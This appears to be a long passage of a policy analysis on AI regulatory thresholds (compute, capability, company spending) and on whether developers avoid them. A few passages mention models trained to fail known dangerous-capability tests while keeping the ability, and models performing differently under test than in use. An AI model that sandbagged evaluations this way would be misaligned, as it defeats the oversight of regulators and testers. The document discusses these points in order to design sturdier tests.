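With several thresholds, more developers would be near one, so small cuts to stay below it might become more common. Steps also work badly if the last one is much bigger than the others. Under the 2024 proposal, registering would have cost little and getting a permit a great deal, so most of the incentive to avoid the law would have remained at the upper threshold.

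A regulator can also keep the notch small by requiring only tests above the line and imposing restrictions only if the results are bad, as Transformer recommends. This suits developers of harmless models, but it gives developers of dangerous models more reason to stay below the line. Say the tests cost $1 million and the safeguards after a bad result cost $50 million. A developer that sees a 2% chance of a bad result expects to pay $2 million. One that sees a 60% chance expects to pay $31 million, and would gain by cutting a run of up to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP to get below the line. The developers that most expect a bad result would have the strongest reason to avoid the tests, so a regulator also needs some way to test models just below the line.

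### When a smaller model is a good result

Lawmakers may be content if developers train smaller models to stay below the threshold, just as a pollution tax works as intended when factories pollute less to avoid paying it. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is safe enough to need no oversight, a developer that stops at that amount of compute removes the risk at a lower cost than inspection would.

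*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly argues for leaving smaller general-purpose models alone, because they had not yet posed extreme risks and covering them would burden regulators as well as developers. This view was reasonable when no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP, but it weakens every year as models of the same size improve.

Training below the line improves safety only if the smaller model without the duties is safer than the larger one with them. It probably is, at least for a while, when a developer cuts its run from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP, because the model will be clearly less capable. If the developer cuts from 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the smaller model is probably not safer, because it will be almost as capable and the public loses the testing and incident reports that would have come with the larger one.

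Reporting and testing duties encourage mainly small cuts in training compute, because only developers near the line gain by stopping below it. Developers would make deep cuts only to avoid something as burdensome as licensing. The argument for welcoming smaller models is therefore stronger for strict laws than for light ones like California's, although few developers have much reason to cut at all under a light law.

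A deep cut also reduces risk only until the developer can make up the difference in other ways. Lorica reports a similar worry at Anthropic that companies could use the time under limits on pretraining to find better ways to train. If training efficiency rose tenfold a year, a developer that cut its training run by 80% could build the model it had originally planned after about eight months and still be below the line.

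## Thresholds based on capability or company size

A developer can use better training methods to build a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. A threshold based on capability would still cover that model, as would one based on company size if the developer is large enough. However, developers could avoid these thresholds in other ways, and deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability takes much more judgment than counting the operations used to train it.

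Most current capability thresholds come from the developers themselves. Anthropic published the first framework setting such thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's law gives these frameworks some legal force, because a large developer must follow the one it publishes. The developer still writes the threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the model has crossed it.

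### Five decisions behind a capability threshold

Using a capability threshold means deciding which ability is dangerous, how to test for it, what score is too high, how much effort to put into eliciting it, and how to interpret the results together. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons leave room for judgment in each of these decisions.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of that kind. Specialists could disagree about how complete the substitution has to be. Anthropic can also change the definition, and it revised CB-2 in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version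 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version of its framework that year. The revisions may well be improvements, but an agency can't rewrite the $100 million line before it estimates the cost of its next rule. A legislature could prevent developers from changing the definition by putting it in the law.

Under a capability threshold, the developer chooses the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, describes trials in which experts planned attacks with the model's help, automated tests of laboratory knowledge, and an exercise in which biologists had 16 hours to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Anthropic plans to drop one automated test, on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. The reason is sensible, but a regulator would want to approve such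 changes, since a company could also find sensible reasons to drop the tests on which its models look most dangerous.

Some capability tests have numerical thresholds. On two long virology tasks related to CB-1, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. If Anthropic had chosen 0.85, only one of the two scores would have counted. Anthropic gives no overall numerical threshold for CB-2, but it asks experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert has given a 4. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, so the result may depend as much on which experts are chosen as on which model they rate.

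A developer can also get a low score by putting little effort into testing. Models with safeguards refuse many questions about weapons, so Anthropic ran much of its testing on a version without safeguards and gave it web search, research tools and extra time to reason. Even that version occasionally refused or did worse than it could have. A real attacker might also spend six months on a plan instead of the 16 hours allowed in a test, and models may perform differently in a test than in ordinary use.

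Finally, someone has to interpret the results. In the crop exercise, two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist and the other three a general microbiologist. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise. It still put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", because the model produced few new ideas, was weak at strategic judgment, and made mistakes that took an expert to catch.

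That conclusion is reasonable, because five teams are too few to settle much and a plant disease specialist is not one of the world's leading weapons experts. But other assessors could have concluded in good faith from the same results that the model crossed the threshold.

### Two close calls in November 2026

Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and judged that it too was below CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes the main evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams again had 16 hours, and 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic described less than two months earlier. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for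 feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major releases, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. But he wanted to know what higher number would have put it above, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If a company never says which results would put a model over the threshold, outsiders will find it hard to show later that the company got the answer wrong. A law could require developers to specify those results before testing. They might commit, for instance, to treating a model as over the threshold if any team without specialists scores at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility.

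Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about another threshold, for models that automate or greatly speed up research. In September, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold because AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration of the company's progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. In November, Anthropic again concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, a few days after METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3.

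An estimate of 1.9 against a line of 2 is much like an estimated cost of $95 million against a line of $100 million. Both depend on a comparison with something nobody observes, which is how fast the researchers would have worked without AI in the first case and how the economy would have done without the rule in the second. Both also have a reasonable range that crosses the line, so the result depends on who picks the figure and how cautious they are.

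### Whether developers would shade their judgments as agencies might

Capability thresholds therefore resemble the agencies' cost estimates more than compute thresholds do, because the party that would bear the duties makes the judgment and outsiders see less of the evidence. CB-2 leaves even more room for avoidance than the $100 million line, because it depends on words like "substitute", and agencies seem to have had the most room to avoid review under similarly vague tests.

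Anthropic has sometimes chosen caution when it was uncertain, however. It treated several models as having reached CB-1 without being sure that they had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 put that model below CB-2, but the company still released it with expanded biological safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, points out that many real decisions fall between the two thresholds and proposes formal warning levels there. In August, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions, from "very low" to "low".

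These are encouraging signs, but Anthropic mostly decides for itself what happens when a model crosses one of its thresholds. If the law banned the release of models that crossed CB-2, honestly reporting that a model had crossed it could cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic's present caution is weak evidence of how it would act then, and even weaker evidence of how less cautious companies would act.

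A correct judgment also doesn't guarantee the safeguards are in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report.

Outside reviewers can check the reasoning as well as the scores. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence in an earlier risk report. But METR thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated R&D, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

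Since April, a trust that helps govern Anthropic has had the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report. A regulator would need the right to order a review itself and to choose the reviewers. It would also need access to a version of the model without safeguards, because outsiders who test the public version may learn only that the model refuses to answer.

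### Avoiding the test or removing the ability

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would discourage developers from testing for them. A developer that never runs the tests has no bad result to report. Less testing would be especially harmful because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. The law therefore needs some other trigger to make developers run the tests.

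Real avoidance of a capability threshold is less of a problem, because a developer that makes its model worse at designing weapons has done what lawmakers wanted. For instance, it might leave detailed virology papers out of the training data without making the model worse at programming. Training just below a compute threshold, by contrast, makes the model slightly worse at everything and may not make it noticeably safer.

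But the developer has to remove the ability, not just hide it. A developer could train a model to do badly on known test questions while keeping it useful for similar work. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, someone else could train the model on the missing papers. Testers can make both harder by keeping some questions secret and by measuring how much of the ability comes back after a little extra training.

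### Using compute first and tests second

Tests also come late, because a developer can plan its compute in advance but can't be sure what a model can do until it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. By the time the results are ready, the developer's staff may already be using the model, or a thief may have copied it.

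Anthropic tests unfinished versions of its models, which helps, but a dangerous ability can still appear between tests. Suppose a run lasts 90 days, the developer tests the model on days 30 and 60, and the ability appears on day 70. The developer might not find out until the final tests finish, perhaps three weeks after the run ends. Rules on protecting a model from theft have to apply before then, so they need a trigger that the developer can check in advance.

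This is the main reason to follow Heim and Koessler and use compute as the first filter and tests as the second. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, though nobody knows that number before release.

The two stages fix each other's main weaknesses. Every developer above the compute line has to run the tests, so none can stay exempt by not testing its models. Developers also have less reason to keep their models small, although those that expect a bad result may still try to stay below the line.

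A low first threshold is harder to avoid. A developer planning a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 23% to stay below a threshold of 10^26, but by 92% to stay below 10^25. But many more models would need testing. To keep the testing manageable, a regulator could require cheap automated tests for every model above 10^25 FLOP and reserve long exercises with human experts for models that do well on them. The first stage should also include models distilled from a covered model.

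The final judgment is just as subjective in a two-stage system. A developer above the first threshold can still choose easy tests or interpret the results in its own favor, so the regulator should set the main tests and have outsiders repeat some of them.

### Covering companies instead of models

Caputo suspects that regulators already depend on having only a few leading companies to track, whatever the legal trigger. In a July 2025 paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose writing this focus on companies into law by applying the rules to large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say a law could instead count only spending on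 computing.

They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous if the firm is badly run. Many financial rules therefore depend on the institution's size. Drug regulators, by contrast, mostly approve one product at a time, because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

A company trigger avoids several problems that arise with counts of compute:

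- The law doesn't have to define when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using.
- It covers small models from large developers, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding but was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.
- It covers dangers outside any single model, such as a stolen training method or dozens of small models working together.

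It also leaves a covered company with no legal reason to make any one model smaller.

The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York already use company size, but only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. Revenue is easy to check because companies have to keep accounts for investors and tax authorities, but it is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory could raise $3 billion, spend most of it on training and have no customers. It would avoid the heavier duties even if it had the world's most capable model, whereas a test based on research spending would cover it.

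### Splitting a company or renting a model

Research spending is harder to define than revenue. Suppose a company spends $1.1 billion a year on its AI staff and chips. If it classifies $150 million of that as customer service and product design, it reports $950 million and stays under Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. Their definition also depends on whether the company aims to build a model with broad, humanlike abilities, and a company could say it is only building a programming tool.

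Such a label is still easier to check than an agency's cost estimate, because most of the spending has already happened and left invoices and payroll records. US companies can also claim tax credits for research, so a company that told the AI regulator it did little research might have told the tax authorities that it did a lot.

A company could also stay under a $1 billion spending threshold by splitting into three developers that each spend $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this before. For example, labor law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and regulators applying banking law look at who controls a firm. They also expect evasion by frontier developers to be obvious because there are so few such companies, perhaps five to ten in the United States.

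That is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for looser arrangements. A large company might spin off its research laboratory, keep 30% of the shares and buy exclusive rights to the models. It would then pay licensing fees instead of funding the research directly, and might no longer legally control the laboratory. The laboratory's spending could also look small if the company lent it chips for free. A law could value free computing at market prices and add together everything that partners spend on the same model. The total should exclude what ordinary customers pay to use a finished model, because otherwise any bank with a chatbot would count as a partner.

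Few companies would gain by spending less just to stay under the line. Suppose, as the earlier calculation did for training compute, that each doubling of research spending brings in the same amount of money. If the duties cost $1.5 million a year, only companies planning to spend between $1 billion and about $1.06 billion would gain by cutting back to $1 billion. If the duties cost $15 million, the range would extend to about $1.18 billion. In percentage terms, these ranges are much narrower than those for a $50 million training run, because the same duties are small next to a $1 billion budget.

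The bigger weakness is that small companies can build dangerous models too. Magic trained an efficient model for about $500,000. Nothing suggests that this model is dangerous, but a company that used a similar method to train a biology model could stay far below every revenue, spending and compute threshold discussed here. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. Caputo expects many more companies to produce frontier models if progress stops depending on huge pretraining runs, which would also make the companies harder to track.

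### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Misclassification | Real avoidance | When the developer knows | Fit to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Hard if the counting rules are clear | Cheap for small cuts, expensive for deep ones | Before training | Rough, and worse as methods improve |
| Capability | Easy if the developer picks and interprets the tests | Hard without making the model safer, unless the developer trains it to fail the tests | After training | Best, if the tests are good |
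| Company revenue | Hard, because of financial accounts | Possible through spin-offs | Before most training runs, if based on last year's revenue | Poor for rich laboratories with few customers |
| Research spending | Possible where the definition of research is loose | Possible through spin-offs and licensing | Usually before training, from the company's budget | Good for frontier companies, poor for small ones |
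| Compute, then tests | Hard at the first stage, easier at the second | Requires a deep cut if the first line is low | Compute before training, test results after | Good above the first line |

A drafter can use different thresholds for different rules. Rules about a company's security and management fit a spending threshold, since they cost about the same however many models the company trains. A duty to run tests fits a low compute threshold, which would also cover smaller companies. Restrictions on release should depend on the test results, because these restrictions cost the most and shouldn't apply to harmless models.

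A law with several thresholds is harder to avoid if crossing any one of them is enough for it to apply. California's heavier duties apply only to companies with both a frontier model and high revenue, so a company can avoid them by staying below either threshold. Even if crossing one threshold were enough, the regulator would still need a power like the European Commission's to designate a dangerous model that falls below all of them.

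## How to tell whether developers are stopping below the line

If developers cut their training runs short to stay under 10^26 FLOP, there should be unusually many models just below that line and unusually few just above it. Economists have found this pattern among US companies near financial reporting thresholds, using thousands of reported figures. But only a few dozen known AI models are anywhere near the legal lines, and outsiders have to guess how much compute most of them used.

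### Counting models on both sides of the line

An analyst starts by sorting models into bins by training compute. Training runs differ by many powers of ten, so each bin should cover the same ratio rather than the same number of operations. With ten bins for every tenfold increase, each bin starts about 26% higher than the one before. The bin just below the US line of 10^26 FLOP starts at 7.9 × 10^25, and the bin just above it ends at 1.26 × 10^26.

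Bins of this width suit a law with light duties. If compliance costs $1.5 million, the earlier estimates imply that only developers planning runs of up to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP would gain by stopping at the line, so the gap above it should be about one bin wide. If a licensing rule costs developers $100 million, the gap should extend to about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or five to six bins.

The analyst then estimates how many models each bin would contain without the law, usually by fitting a smooth curve through the bins further from the line. In this invented example, the curve falls by one model per bin:

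| Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Models expected | Models found |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0–6.3 | 12 | 12 |
| 6.3–7.9 | 11 | 11 |
| 7.9–10.0 | 10 | 16 |
| 10.0–12.6 | 9 | 3 |
| 12.6–15.8 | 8 | 8 |
| 15.8–20.0 | 7 | 7 |

The bin just below the line holds six more models than expected, and the bin just above it holds six fewer. If ten is the right expectation for the lower bin, a count of 16 or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time, which is only suggestive. The shortfall above the line makes the case much stronger. When 19 models fall into these two bins, 16 or more would land in the lower one by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

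These percentages are easy to get wrong. If the curve should have given 12 models instead of ten, the 5% becomes 16%. An analyst who looks for an excess in ten bins, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so it is best to choose the bins before seeing the data. The calculation also treats every model as a separate decision, although one company may train four models of similar size.

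The analyst should also compare the excess of models just below the line before and after the law, since an excess that was already there can't be a response to it. This comparison is difficult for AI because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a model near 10^26 FLOP was exceptional in 2024 but will be ordinary by 2028. The analyst can address this by measuring each model against the largest run of its time, or by repeating the test at a placebo line, such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, where no duties begin.

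It is also hard to choose the "before" period for a before-and-after comparison. Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations from October 2023 to January 2025, and California's law started using it in January 2026. No US duty applied at that threshold for about a year in between, but developers could see new laws coming for much of that year.

### Companies that kept their shares below a threshold

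US securities law bases many duties on a company's public float, the market value of the shares not held by managers, directors and other insiders. Companies with a float of $75 million or more generally have to pay an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls. Congress created this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

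Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, collected about 161,000 yearly float figures from company filings for 1993 to 2015. He sorted those between $50 million and $150 million into $1 million bins and fitted a curve to the counts, leaving out the region from $66 million to $83 million. For 1993 to 2002, he found no excess around $75 million. For 2003 to 2015, he found 257 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,334 he expected, an excess of 19%. If the observations were independent, random variation in a count that size would typically be about 37, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

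The excess of companies has two peaks, one right below $75 million and a larger one between $69 million and $71 million. The law measures float on a single day, and companies can't control their share price that day, so some leave a margin. A developer has much better control over its training compute. Bunching among AI models should therefore be closer to the line, though only someone with accurate compute totals would see it.

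Dharmapala also found fewer missing companies above the line than extra ones below it. Some companies that would have been just above the line may have left the stock market and disappeared from the data. When he based his expectations on the years before the law, the two numbers were much closer. Someone studying AI models could face the same problem, because a developer might cancel a model instead of shrinking it.

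In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021) studied three float thresholds that applied at different times. For each threshold, they compared years when it applied with years when it did not.

| Threshold | What a company avoids by staying below | Years with the rule | Years without it | Largest float worth reducing | Net yearly cost of the duties at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
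| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | 1994–2007 | 2009–2018 | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | Checks on internal controls, earlier filing deadlines | 2003–2007 | 1994–2002 | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | Losing the lighter rules for newly listed companies | 2012–2018 | 1997–2011 | $838 million | $713,000 |

The study found bunching at all three thresholds in the years with the rule, but not in the years without it or at three placebo thresholds. This is strong evidence that the rules caused the bunching, since any other cause would have had to start or stop when the rules did and act at the same amounts.

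Share prices blur the pattern, so Ewens and colleagues didn't simply count companies right below the line. They compared the share of companies below each level of float with and without the rule, and measured the area A between the two curves. Suppose every company within a distance d above the line moves down to it. The area is then roughly a triangle with a base of d and a height of f × d, where f is the expected density of companies at the line. Some companies that would gain by moving don't do so, and if they make up a share s, the distance is

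d = √(2A ÷ ((1 − s) × f))

At the $75 million threshold, d is about $20 million, so a company with a float of $95 million would do equally well by moving below the threshold or staying above it. The researchers found that companies reduced their float mostly by paying more to shareholders and borrowing more, and they estimated the cost of doing this from earlier estimates of the cost of excess debt. For the company at $95 million, this cost should equal the net cost of the duties.

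The dollar amounts are less certain than the bunching. Dharmapala estimates a net cost of $4 million to $6 million over the years a company expects to stay below $75 million. At the 7% discount rate that Ewens and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, $122,000 a year forever is worth about $1.7 million today. Surveys tend to give higher figures, perhaps because companies exaggerate their costs to win lighter rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the paper, puts their estimates 10% to 70% below those in previous studies and surveys. A legislature that wants to know how much developers would give up to avoid a law should be wary of asking them.

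Bunching also doesn't show how companies got below the line. Buying back shares is real avoidance. But Dharmapala describes a study by Gao that found companies facing higher compliance costs counted more shares as belonging to insiders, which is closer to misclassification. Both tactics produce the same excess of companies just below the line.

### Too few models and too much error

A 19% excess was easy to detect among more than 1,300 observations. If only ten models were expected in the bin, a 19% excess would be about two extra models, and chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about 30% of the time. An analyst would need about 75 expected models in the bin to have a 50% chance of detecting a 19% excess at the usual 5% significance level.

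Reaching 75 models in a bin could take about 50 years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, or about 1.5 a year per bin if they were spread evenly over ten bins. At that rate, even the ten expected models in the invented example would take almost seven years. The wait near 10^26 FLOP may be shorter, because smaller developers will reach that line as the largest runs move past it. But even Ewens and colleagues, who chose their method because it tolerates small samples, had a few thousand companies to work with.

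Errors in the estimates are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, which runs the best-known public database of AI models, describes its "confident" estimates as accurate within a factor of three. If a confident estimate is 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, a range of more than nine bins. Its "likely" estimates are accurate within a factor of ten and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

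When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. In a check on models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU line, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the model had used 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

Suppose about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of two of the truth, with errors equally likely in both directions. Only 13% of the models that belong in a bin would then be assigned to it. In the invented example, these errors would blur together the excess of models below the line and the shortfall above it. The expected excess just below the line would shrink from six models to less than a tenth of a model, so nobody using those estimates could detect the bunching.

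More models would reduce the effect of chance, but the analyst would need more accurate compute totals to restore the sharp edge at the line. Even the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts from developers is wider than one bin.

### Chips designed to fit under an export limit

The AI industry has already produced one clear case of designing a product to fit under a legal threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The restriction applied to chips that met two tests:

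- they could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- they scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the connection speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

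Nobody needed a bunching test to detect this avoidance, because Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's criteria for reduced export control. Customers gave up fairly little. Slower connections matter when thousands of chips train one model, but engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The Commerce Department revised the limits in October 2023, a year after introducing them. It dropped the test for connection speed, so a chip's processing power alone could bring it under the restriction. It also added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, so that a company couldn't get around the limit by combining several smaller chips. The revised rules restricted the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 for processing power, just under a lower limit of 2,400 in the revised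 rules. In April 2025 the government began to require a license for the H20 too.

Nvidia had much more to gain from staying below a limit than most AI developers would. A chip above the limit needed a license that the government would probably refuse, so staying below preserved sales worth billions of dollars, while a developer that stays below California's line avoids some reports. Nvidia's Chinese customers also couldn't legally buy its better chips, but a developer that trains a smaller model has to compete with developers that trained larger ones. The case is most relevant to what developers might do under strict licensing or a ban.

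The 2022 limits applied only to chips that met both a processing-power test and a connection-speed test, so Nvidia could avoid them by reducing connection speed and keeping all the processing power. A single compute threshold doesn't have this weakness, because a developer can stay below it only by using less counted compute, though it may be able to shift work into distillation or something else the law leaves out.

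Chips are also easier to monitor than training runs. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications and customers can measure them, so a redesign is obvious within weeks. But a developer can shorten a training run without telling anyone outside the company.

### Known models near the two lines

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP, and gave numerical estimates for 25 of them. Six of those estimates were between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the EU line. No other range of the same width held more than five. If developers had been stopping just below the line, the range just above it should have been unusually empty.

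This is weak evidence against avoidance, however, because the models' developers had little reason to care about the line. Five of the six models came out before the AI Act became law in August 2024, and the sixth, Pangu Ultra, came from the Chinese company Huawei. These models are more useful as a rough picture of the distribution without the law.

The list also leaves out models below the line, where bunching would appear. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP, though it couldn't rule out that they were above it, and it doesn't give compute totals for them. These models would form a large cluster just below the line if most of them used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but not if they were spread between 10^24 and 10^25.

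A single judgment about a model's compute can move it across the line. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much. The reasoning is sensible, but it leaves an analyst looking for bunching with one fewer model below the line and one more above it.

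The list has almost no models near 10^26 FLOP. The closest estimates are 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI thinks Opus 4 could have used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. A bunching test can't work with only two models when one of them could be on either side of the threshold.

Comparing the number of models above the line with a forecast isn't much better. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. If the actual number were 15, the shortfall could be due to avoidance, lower investment than expected, or a shift to smaller models.

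*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will be above the EU line by the end of 2028. As the paper notes, the forecast doesn't account for the possibility that the rules could make companies less willing to release such models. It could therefore serve as a baseline for how many models to expect if developers weren't avoiding the line, but the top of the range is three times the bottom, so even a large effect could go unnoticed.

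### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

At first sight, OpenAI's GPT-5 looks like a possible case of a developer avoiding a compute threshold. Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives commercial and technical reasons for the decrease. OpenAI had found that extra training after pretraining brought much better returns. In the article's illustration, spending $2 million on the new methods made $20 million of pretraining as useful as $200 million had been previously. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and time, while competitors were already ahead in programming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh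 You says he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and considered this a disaster.

Epoch AI doesn't mention regulation, but that is weak evidence that regulation played no part, since OpenAI hadn't explained its choice in detail. A more useful test is to compare what OpenAI did with what it would have done if it had been trying to avoid a threshold.

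Keeping GPT-5 below 10^26 FLOP would not have spared OpenAI any US duties at the time, because the model came out after Biden's order ended and before California's law took effect. OpenAI might still have been preparing for later laws. The EU's duties had just begun, but avoiding them would have required staying below 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 was probably well above that, since Epoch AI estimates that even the older GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

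It isn't even clear that GPT-4.5 was above the US line. The estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is below it. But Epoch AI also compares the model's cost with that of Grok 4, which it says cost about $500 million and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and got similar compute per dollar, it used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the line.

The best evidence is the size of OpenAI's next model. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5 small to avoid regulation, it should have kept GPT-6 small too, particularly once California's law was in force. Epoch AI correctly predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs after it learned to use the new methods at scale. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the New York Times put the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations, almost ten times California's threshold.

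Models can also cluster below a threshold when developers aren't avoiding it. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers were mainly getting better returns elsewhere than from larger training runs, but someone who saw all those models below 10^26 FLOP might have blamed the threshold. Avoidance should produce a narrower cluster, close to the line.

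No developer appears to have said publicly that it limited a training run because of a compute threshold. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because a company that had would have little reason to announce it.

### Anthropic's models in 2026

A statement from Anthropic again raises the question of whether developers are stopping below the line. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic said when it published its pretraining losses that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after pretraining, and often considerably less. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers most of the Claude models released this year, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

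The 10^26 figure matches California's and New York's line, but that could be a coincidence or a convenient way to describe the models. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, so it would gain little by keeping one below the line. A developer trying to avoid the line would also normally use as much compute as it could without crossing it, whereas these models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

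Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the total compute used to train each model. Ten models scattered between 2 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP would suggest that it had simply become more efficient, but if all ten fell between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26, that would be hard to explain without the threshold.

The statement also shows that a careful outsider's estimate can be far off. Nesov had estimated from hardware and prices that the Opus 4 models initially used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put them well above the line. He now thinks some of them were below 10^26, which would make his estimate at least three times too high for those models.

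### Records that would settle the question

Regulators could do much better than outsiders if they asked for the right records. Epoch AI's public database already has fields for compute used after pretraining, hardware utilization and power draw during training, according to DataHub, but developers rarely publish enough to fill them in. For a line at 10^26 FLOP, a regulator could require the following for every run above about 2 × 10^25:

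- the final itemized compute total, calculated from logs and accurate to within a few percent;
- the planned total when managers approved the run, with the date and reason for every later change;
- the planned and actual training schedule, including how the developer reduced the size of its adjustments toward the end;
- the chips it reserved, the hours it used them, their utilization and the power they drew;
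- its internal forecasts of how well larger and smaller versions would perform;
- any later training, any earlier models it reused, and the places where it offered the finished model.

The reports have to cover models well below the line, because an analyst needs data from both sides to estimate how many models to expect near it. The regulator should also ask for the same records from the years before the law, while companies still have them. It could publish the number of models in each compute range without naming developers, though with so few developers it might have to combine several years to protect confidential information.

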